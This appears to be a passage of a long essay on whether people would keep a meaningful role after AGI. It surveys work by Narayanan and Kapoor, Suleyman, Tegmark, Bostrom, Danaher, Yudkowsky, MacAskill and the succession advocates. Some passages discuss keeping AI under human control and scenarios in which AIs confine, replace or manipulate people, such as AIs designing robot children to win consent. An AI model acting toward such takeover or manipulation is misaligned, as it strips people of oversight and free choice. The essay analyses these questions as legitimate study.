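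### The workshop of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, researchers met at an event called Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria to discuss what a stable society might look like after AGI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, organized it with colleagues. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that lasts because nobody with the power to change it has a reason to.

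According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, speakers disagreed about whether competition between states harms their citizens. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, used historical examples to argue that technological competition can push states to do less for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a mathematical model in which some equilibria preserve citizens' welfare, for instance when only two states compete, though the real world has more than two. Richard Ngo suggested that healthy relationships between unequal parties, such as parents and children, might be a model for living beside much more powerful beings. But children usually grow up, and they do well in those relationships partly because evolution gave parents strong reasons to love them.

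The workshop didn't issue a joint conclusion. Duvenaud himself concluded that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the situation under control.

Duvenaud's verdict, like Russell's unsuccessful search for a description of a good world, deserves some weight because the speakers had thought about the problem and had good reason to announce a solution. But he had already argued in print that the problem was severe, so he may be hard to satisfy. The field was also very young, and the speakers had only a day of short talks to find an answer.

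### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the future that Restrepo and Kulveit assume. In "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). These technologies changed the world a great deal, but over decades, and people stayed in charge.

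Their main argument is about speed. They separate the invention of a technology from its use in products and from its spread through society. Jotwell illustrates this with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slow because firms have to change how they work, and regulators and customers have to trust the result. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

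This slowness would give people time to decide how much to hand over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, including deciding what it should do and checking what it has done. They think people can limit AI without first solving alignment, using methods familiar from other risky technologies, such as monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops. If they are right, people would still be needed for work and still have a say.

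However, this conclusion depends partly on superintelligence not arriving. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by a group that forecasts rapid progress, describes Narayanan and Kapoor as treating superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". The group also disputes their claims about slow adoption and control without alignment. Doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive don't help predict life alongside it. Only the argument about slow adoption would still apply in that world, and it would support only a delay.

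Interest in the "normal technology" essay rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned these new supporters that a single product was a poor reason to change their minds. The same reasoning applies to anyone who adopts the opposing view because of one impressive product.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of the code at Anthropic, that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed over almost all their coding to it, and that businesses were adopting AI faster than any previous technology. He accepts that some industries will take years to adopt it, but says that slow adoption will "merely buy us time". If established companies are slow to adopt AI, he expects startups to help them or replace them.

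His evidence is quite strong for programming and weaker for everything else. An AI company is about the easiest place for AI to spread, since its staff understand the product and can fix it. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Hospitals and courts would be a better test. In May 2026 Thompson still considered it unsettled whether AI is a normal technology, and it may remain so until more cautious industries have either changed or resisted change.

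### Control as a design aim

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to build superintelligence that people control. In "Towards Humanist Superintelligence" (November 2025), he proposed very capable AI that would always serve people, with limits on how far it could act by itself. He prefers systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis and clean energy, to a single system that can do anything. He also admits that nobody has a reassuring answer to how people would contain an AI designed to keep getting smarter than them.

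In this view, people keep control because of the builders' choices, rather than because society changes slowly, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's view. That gives more reason to expect people to keep a say over the future than to expect their work to be needed. A hospital could have an AI that diagnoses every disease better than its doctors but never treats anyone without their permission. The doctors would be in control, but patients would be better off if the doctors always gave permission.

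The human say would then be a reserved role, and an expensive one. If the machine is usually right, each hour it waits for approval is a loss, and a rival company whose machine doesn't wait will be faster. Kulveit and colleagues describe this pressure. One company can resist it for a while, particularly if it is as rich as Microsoft, but resisting it for generations would probably take rules that bind every company and every major country. An aim stated in an essay is some evidence of what one executive wants to build, but very little evidence of what his competitors will sell in 2050.

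### What each argument supports, and for how long

| Reason to expect a role | Part of the role it supports | How long it lasts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage | Some paid work | Until dealing with people costs more than it saves | Costly computing and affordable land and energy, if the work is to pay a living wage |
| Difficulty of physical work | Needed work | Until robots are good and cheap | Slow progress in robotics |
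| Buyers who want a person | Needed work, and mattering to others | As long as the taste lasts | Customers with money to spend |
| Slow adoption | Needed work and a say | Perhaps decades | AI that stays short of superintelligence, or institutions that are slow to use it |
| Control by design | A say | As long as builders and governments keep to it | Rivals who accept the same limits |

None of these arguments shows that people would understand much of their world, and without that understanding their say in decisions is less valuable. A voter choosing between two energy plans that no human can follow may ask an AI which one she would prefer. She would still have a vote, but the AI's answer would largely determine her choice.

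The arguments also interact over time, because rules that reserve decisions for people are easiest to pass while governments still need those people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, a trade union that demands human judges and limits on data centers can back those demands by shutting down the railways, but only until the trains are automated.

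## Can a future be good if people have no recognizable role in it?

If the economic and political arguments for a human role fail, people could still end up rich, healthy and safe without being needed. Someone who assumes that every good future has an important place for people may leave this possibility out of her forecasts. She might also judge a future by whether people have jobs, and so reject a good one or accept a bad one.

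### Tegmark's twelve futures

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017), eight of which include superintelligence. In one of those eight, machines get rid of people. The other seven are more varied than the stories about coexistence, helpful companions and departing machines.

| Scenario | Arrangement | What people have left |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, machines and mixtures of the two live under shared property rights | Their own zones and property |
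| Benevolent dictator | An AI enforces strict rules, and people choose between regions devoted to art, religion, games and so on | Plenty to do, but no say over the main rules |
| Gatekeeper | An AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Most of what people do now, with limits on technology |
| Protector god | A hidden AI looks after people | A feeling of control |
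| Enslaved god | People confine an AI and use its inventions | Control, for whoever holds the keys |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people as zoos keep animals | Survival |
| Descendants | AIs gently replace people, who come to see them as their children | A comfortable last generation |

The benevolent dictator scenario in Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* resembles Iain M. Banks's Culture, but with more AI control over people. None of the book's twelve scenarios has the machines leave, as they do in *Her*. The protector god scenario is the hardest to classify, because people in it would say they had a role even though they mostly wouldn't have one.

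Tegmark finds something objectionable in every scenario and invites readers to give their own preferences in an online survey. In the book, he poses seven questions: whether superintelligence should exist, whether humans should remain, merge with machines or be replaced, who should be in control, whether AIs should be conscious, what to do about pleasure and suffering, whether life should spread into space, and whether a civilization needs a purpose we would respect. Even two answers to each would give 128 combinations, though some make little sense. The survey can show that readers want different things but not which future is likely, and people who answer a survey about a book on AI aren't typical of the public.

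### What Bostrom thinks would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that AI has gone well and asks what people would live for. He arranges utopias in levels. The mildest has better laws and customs, the next has plenty, and the one after that has no jobs. In a "post-instrumental" world, people don't need to make an effort for any practical purpose. In a "plastic" one, they can also reshape their bodies and minds as they like.

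In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls losing your job to a machine "shallow redundancy". According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom considers this fairly manageable if the culture teaches people to enjoy art, nature, sports and conversation. Deep redundancy affects leisure too. Going to the gym is pointless if tiny robots can exercise your muscles while you sleep, and so is studying a language if a machine can edit it into your brain.

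Bostrom answers deep redundancy with what The Independent reports he calls "five rings of defence". One is pleasure, and another is the richness of an experience, such as delight in a beautiful view or a mathematical proof. A third is activity that is worth doing for its own sake. A fourth is artificial purpose, which golfers give themselves when they decide to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. The last is "sociocultural entanglement", meaning the ties to other people and to traditions that call for a particular person to do something.

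The first two rings don't give anyone a role, and golf gives people a reserved one. Sociocultural entanglement is more promising. Bostrom explains it with two people, A and B, in Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024). A wants B's wishes to come true, and B wants A to do a certain thing herself. A can't hand the job to a machine, because then B wouldn't get what he wanted. If Rosa's brother wants her to bake his birthday cake, a better cake from a robot is no substitute, so she has a needed role, although a small one.

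The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds some of this gimmicky. In his version, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save. The complaint is fair when people adopt wishes to keep each other busy, because both would be as well off without the scheme. It doesn't apply to Rosa's brother if he has wanted her cakes since he was six. Bostrom also points to traditions, which a community can't carry on by building robots to perform its rituals.

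The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that in a post-instrumental world, where human effort is no longer needed for practical ends, AI would be better than people even at child care. But when the subject came up in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom said that relationships were one of the more plausible sources of purpose that could survive in such a world. He argued that if someone secretly replaced a father with a robot that did everything better, his child would lose something even if she never noticed, because the relationship she valued would have ended.

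So a father could lose every task of parenting and still matter to his daughter as her father. But the argument is about continuing existing relationships, and it applies less strongly to those that never start. A child raised by machines from birth would have no human parent to miss. Bostrom himself wonders whether a generation that grows up with AI companions would see a preference for real people as one of their elders' hang-ups.

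He also suggests that people in a solved world might notice reasons for acting that they now barely see. He compares these "quiet values" to stars that the sun hides during the day. People now give so much attention to pain and injustice that honoring one's ancestors, or giving a life a beautiful shape, seems unimportant by comparison. The idea is attractive, but it is hard to test before a solved world exists, and some people may find very few of these values even then.

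Whether these lives would be meaningful depends partly on which theory of meaning one accepts. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's account, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something valuable, which deeply redundant people couldn't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good isn't enough. He offers a theory on which it can be enough, but Hammerton says he doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning.

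### A life of games

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher is more enthusiastic about redundancy. He thinks work makes most people miserable and that we should hasten its end. He does worry about automation outside work, because machines that manage our attention and make our decisions could leave us having things done for us instead of doing them ourselves. His preferred solution is for us to spend our lives inventing and playing games and exploring virtual worlds. His essay *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) separates the loss of income from the loss of meaning. A basic income might make up for lost wages, but people would still need something to replace the purpose their jobs gave them.

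Danaher's case builds on two other philosophers. Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it. Players accept these rules because the rules make the game possible. Thomas Hurka added that doing something difficult is valuable in itself. Because a game's goal is trivial, nearly all the value of playing comes from playing well. In a post for IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher argues that Hurka's analysis could be a blueprint for a good life after work.

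On this view, superintelligence reduces the value of a game no more than helicopters have reduced the value of mountaineering. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Alexander also worries that sports could become too predictable. Suppose scientists could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she will lift in two years. The contest would then show only who had missed a training session. If people could also redesign their bodies, they might compete mostly over which designs the rules allow. Chess has survived machines that outplay people, but that doesn't answer this worry, which is about knowing too much about the players. Players could agree to remain ignorant, but they would have to keep that agreement for a very long time.

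The larger objection is that Hurka's argument supports the value of games but doesn't show that games are enough. He accepts that if two activities are equally difficult, the one with a valuable goal is better. A doctor who ended malaria would have done something difficult and achieved a valuable goal, while a champion in a virtual world would only have done something difficult. Danaher can reply that few people have a job like the doctor's. Someone who hates cleaning offices at night might lose very little by giving up the job for games, but a hospice nurse might lose a lot.

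### Growing into greater minds

Yudkowsky objected to the Culture because its Minds leave humans without the main role. He proposed instead that people become greater minds themselves. In "31 Laws of Fun" (2009), he says that people should get smarter fast enough to take on new challenges, but slowly enough to absorb each change. Someone who became a thousand times more intelligent overnight might have little use for her memories, her friends or anything she had wanted the day before.

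Gradually improving people would help them keep understanding the world, and perhaps keep a say in it, but they would stop being recognizably human. After ten thousand years of such improvement, a woman might have an important role that nobody alive now could recognize. Whether this counts as humanity keeping its place depends on whether a long chain of small changes preserves what matters about a person. Growing up is also a chain of small changes, and most adults think they survived it, though few would call their seven-year-old selves their equals.

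Growth by itself gives people something to do but doesn't make them needed. Pace is also a practical problem, because if people double their abilities every century and machines double theirs every year, the gap keeps widening however well people do. So the plan requires powerful machines to stop growing, or at least to stay out of the areas where people are still learning.

In "Eutopia is Scary" (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a much better future would also upset us. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin, who was clever and forward-looking, to the present. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also find parts of it disgusting and frightening. Yudkowsky notes that ordinary utopias and dystopias both confirm their readers' existing moral views. A real future won't do this if people's values improve as much as their machines do.

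This is a good reason not to reject a future just because it is disturbing, but it gives no reason to welcome one, since bad futures would disturb us too. To judge our present, Franklin would need to ask about infant mortality and slavery, and talk to people living now.

### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

In "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly" (2021), Karnofsky argues that described utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, and homogeneous because one writer's idea of a good life has to suit everybody. They also tend to sound alien, because a very different world leaves out the particular things people love most, such as their own friends and town.

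Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that a world just like ours but without childhood leukemia is plainly better. But he said that after enough such improvements, the result stops being attractive, as can happen with cosmetic surgery. He suggests that our goals depend on where we are now, so imagining a very different world is like imagining someone else's life.

If readers feel some dislike for any unfamiliar world, even a good one, then their dislike of a future where people have no recognizable role is poor evidence that its inhabitants would be unhappy. But part of the reaction may be more informative. Someone who reads about a painless life of art and games and thinks "but nobody would need me" is saying that she values being needed, not just that she is bored.

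Alexander thinks Bostrom should have passed a stricter test: writing stories set inside the utopia, about people whose lives readers could recognize as happy and meaningful. Alexander wasn't sure he could write one himself. The test is useful for finding gaps in a plan because the author has to describe what people do on an ordinary day. Failing it is less informative, because the lack of conflict that makes novelists avoid such worlds also makes their inhabitants' lives look empty. The shortage of stories and the apparent emptiness are therefore not two separate signs that something is wrong.

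Some of Alexander's suggestions would be easier to write about. He picks up Bostrom's passing mention of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. Somebody then has to decide what to do if she changes her mind and calls for help. Alexander thinks politics over such questions could be a source of meaning that Bostrom mostly overlooks. It would give people a real say over something important, provided they didn't just ask the machines what to decide.

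### How a pleasant future could miss most of the good

In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) raise almost the opposite worry, that a future people would love might still be a great waste. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to live as they like, at peace and with nature restored. They ask whether this would achieve even half the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach.

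Moorhouse and MacAskill count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the better one and extinction is preferable to a guarantee of the lesser one. So a person who thinks the common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best future should prefer a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that on most plausible moral views the target is very demanding.

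Scale is one reason a future can fall short. If value grows in proportion to the resources that good lives use, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because that is roughly how many galaxies are within reach. Many people will reject a view on which a happy galaxy achieves almost none of the possible value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a future can fall short on quality, which is more relevant to a human role.

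In their simple model, the value of a future is the product of several independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores might measure happiness, freedom, diversity and so on. With five of them, the average value is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03

although the average score is 0.5. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. One that beats three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, about 7% as much.

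Suppose one of the five scores measures how far people act for themselves in ways that matter. A comfortable future in which people have no role scores 0.1 on this measure and 0.9 on the other four. A more mediocre future scores 0.7 on all five.

| | Average score | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, no role | 0.74 | 0.066 |
| Mediocre, with a role | 0.70 | 0.168 |

Averaging makes the future without a human role slightly better, while multiplying makes the future with one about two and a half times as good. Bostrom hopes that great pleasure could make up for a loss of meaning, which requires something closer to averaging. Anyone who thinks a life without agency is hollow, however pleasant, is closer to multiplying.

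We can't tell from the model which is right. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also points out that multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result, even though a future full of suffering could be worse than an empty one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't assume that agency counts toward how good a future is. They discuss a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If a good life also needs things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, this future loses almost everything of value. If only conscious experience matters, it would be a mistake to fill the universe with striving and friendship, because the same resources could support far more bliss. Preserving a lasting human role would then have the same drawback.

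A low score on their scale can also sound worse than it is. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future as barren because it has only a tiny fraction of the best possible value. Our own world without any of its pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of that value. People who would be delighted with the common-sense utopia are right that it is wonderful, but they may be wrong to assume that nothing much better was available.

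### Letting machines take over

Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. A world where people have died out and morally valuable machines have replaced them therefore doesn't count as extinction. Supporters of succession, the view that AI may rightly replace humanity as the main bearer of value, think such a world could be a success.

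The best-known version of the idea is in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). He saw intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but eventually the machines would go their own way and humans, their aged parents, would "silently fade away". He thought this was a natural end for parents and no reason for sadness.

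Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training machines by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. He set out his reasons in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority or shared view directs what humanity does.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

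He adds that people can choose whether to regard these beings as their children or as strangers. But his four steps are a forecast, and they could all come true in a future that is terrible for everyone. The forecast is also open to question, since countries without a common government still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the cleverest people rarely rule. Superintelligence could surpass people by much more than the cleverest people surpass others, though, so the second example offers limited comfort.

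Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, is more concerned with which machines take over. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. He thinks it would need to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He opposes a reckless race to build AI because it could produce a successor with neither quality.

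His condition is demanding, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. If highly intelligent machines that felt nothing replaced people, then on many views everything that mattered would be gone. A supporter of succession therefore has good reason to want people to survive for a long time, even if she would be happy for machines to replace them eventually.

### Favoring one's own kind

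In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalls an argument between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page defended digital life and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for treating some beings as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. The philosopher Bernard Williams had already answered a similar charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought people could side with humans without first proving that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe. In his view, we make all our value judgments from a human point of view, and loyalty to those who share it isn't the same as racism.

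Most people accept that a mother has a special reason to save her own daughter before a stranger, even when she knows the stranger is more gifted. People may have similar reasons to care about humanity's languages, families and unfinished work. Comparing humanity to a parent also counts against Moravec, because parents usually die of old age, and people think badly of children who hasten their deaths.

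A footnote by Bostrom, quoted in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), imagines advanced visitors who insist on preserving Earth's ecosystem in its natural splendor, including its predators, by which they mean psychopaths. The example is about how people talk about nature, but it also counts against preserving humanity exactly as it is out of loyalty. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that we presumably wouldn't insist on people in their current form doing "the same old human things" for millions of years.

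Even where loyalty is justified, it is mainly a reason to keep people alive and treat them well. It doesn't follow that they must also be given a role, just as a mother who saves her daughter isn't obliged to find her a job.

### Who would have to agree

Succession seems much more acceptable if people choose it. If everyone freely and gradually decided to have fewer children, or to become something else, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But a few companies could not justify displacing eight billion people who had said no, however good the machines that replaced them were.

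Tegmark's descendants scenario falls between these cases. The AIs limit how many children people can have and give families charming robot children who learn their parents' values and make them proud. The last humans think they are the luckiest generation ever. But the AIs designed the robots to win people over, so people's happiness is weak evidence that they agreed freely. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the same difficulty for futures in which humanity survives. People might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, until they were satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

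For consent to matter much, people would need to give it before anyone reshaped what they want, and they would need real alternatives. Consent from a majority would not be enough. A family who want to keep living as they are lose nothing when their neighbors upload themselves, as long as the neighbors leave them enough land and power to live on.

### Does calling it good beg the question?

Someone who says that a future in which people have no role would be good because everyone in it is happy has assumed that happiness is what matters. This will not persuade a person who thinks that acting, deciding and contributing are parts of a good life. She would think a world without them lacks some of the good, just as a world without friendship would, even if everyone in it were content.

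It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of defining "good" to include an important role for people. A good AI future then keeps that role by definition, and we learn nothing about what to expect from the claim that it will. Similarly, defining "aligned" to include the role makes P(role | aligned) equal to 1, and the only remaining uncertainty is whether anyone can build such an AI.

Saying how much a role is worth would be more informative than saying only whether agency is part of the good. Someone might think agency essential and still prefer a world where people have no role but nobody's child dies to today's world, where millions of people lose children. Or they might accept a few more years of illness in exchange for being needed.

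### Disagreeing about values and about probability

The economist Robin Hanson's review *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, includes both kinds of disagreement. He thinks it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world of far more capable beings. Evidence about economics and politics is relevant to that forecast. He also says he is much more interested in what the greater creatures would do than in what someone like him might do there, and evidence about wages or robots could not show that interest to be mistaken.

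Hanson adds that values change. He thinks Bostrom's utopia suits people like Bostrom, who says little about honor or having countless descendants, which mattered enormously to many earlier societies. Hanson's point is a prediction about what people will want, so it connects the two disagreements. If future people don't care about being needed, an AI that serves their wishes has less reason to keep them needed. But today's readers can still regret that change, just as Hanson's ancestors might have regretted how values have changed since their time.

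Kulveit and colleagues, who described gradual disempowerment, and Sutton both think that people could well lose their power to machines, but they disagree about whether to resist. Other people might agree that losing a human role would be a disaster but disagree about whether it will happen. Whether it will happen and whether it would be bad are separate questions, so it is a mistake to argue that machines will take over and therefore should, or that a world without a human role would be unbearable and therefore won't come about.

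People who disagree about values can still agree to keep people in charge for now. A society that does so for another century can hand over power later if long reflection favors it, but one that has replaced people can't bring them back to ask them. During the wait, though, people will die of diseases that a less cautious society would have cured. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through. It could make this mistake either by giving the future to machines or by reserving it for humans forever.
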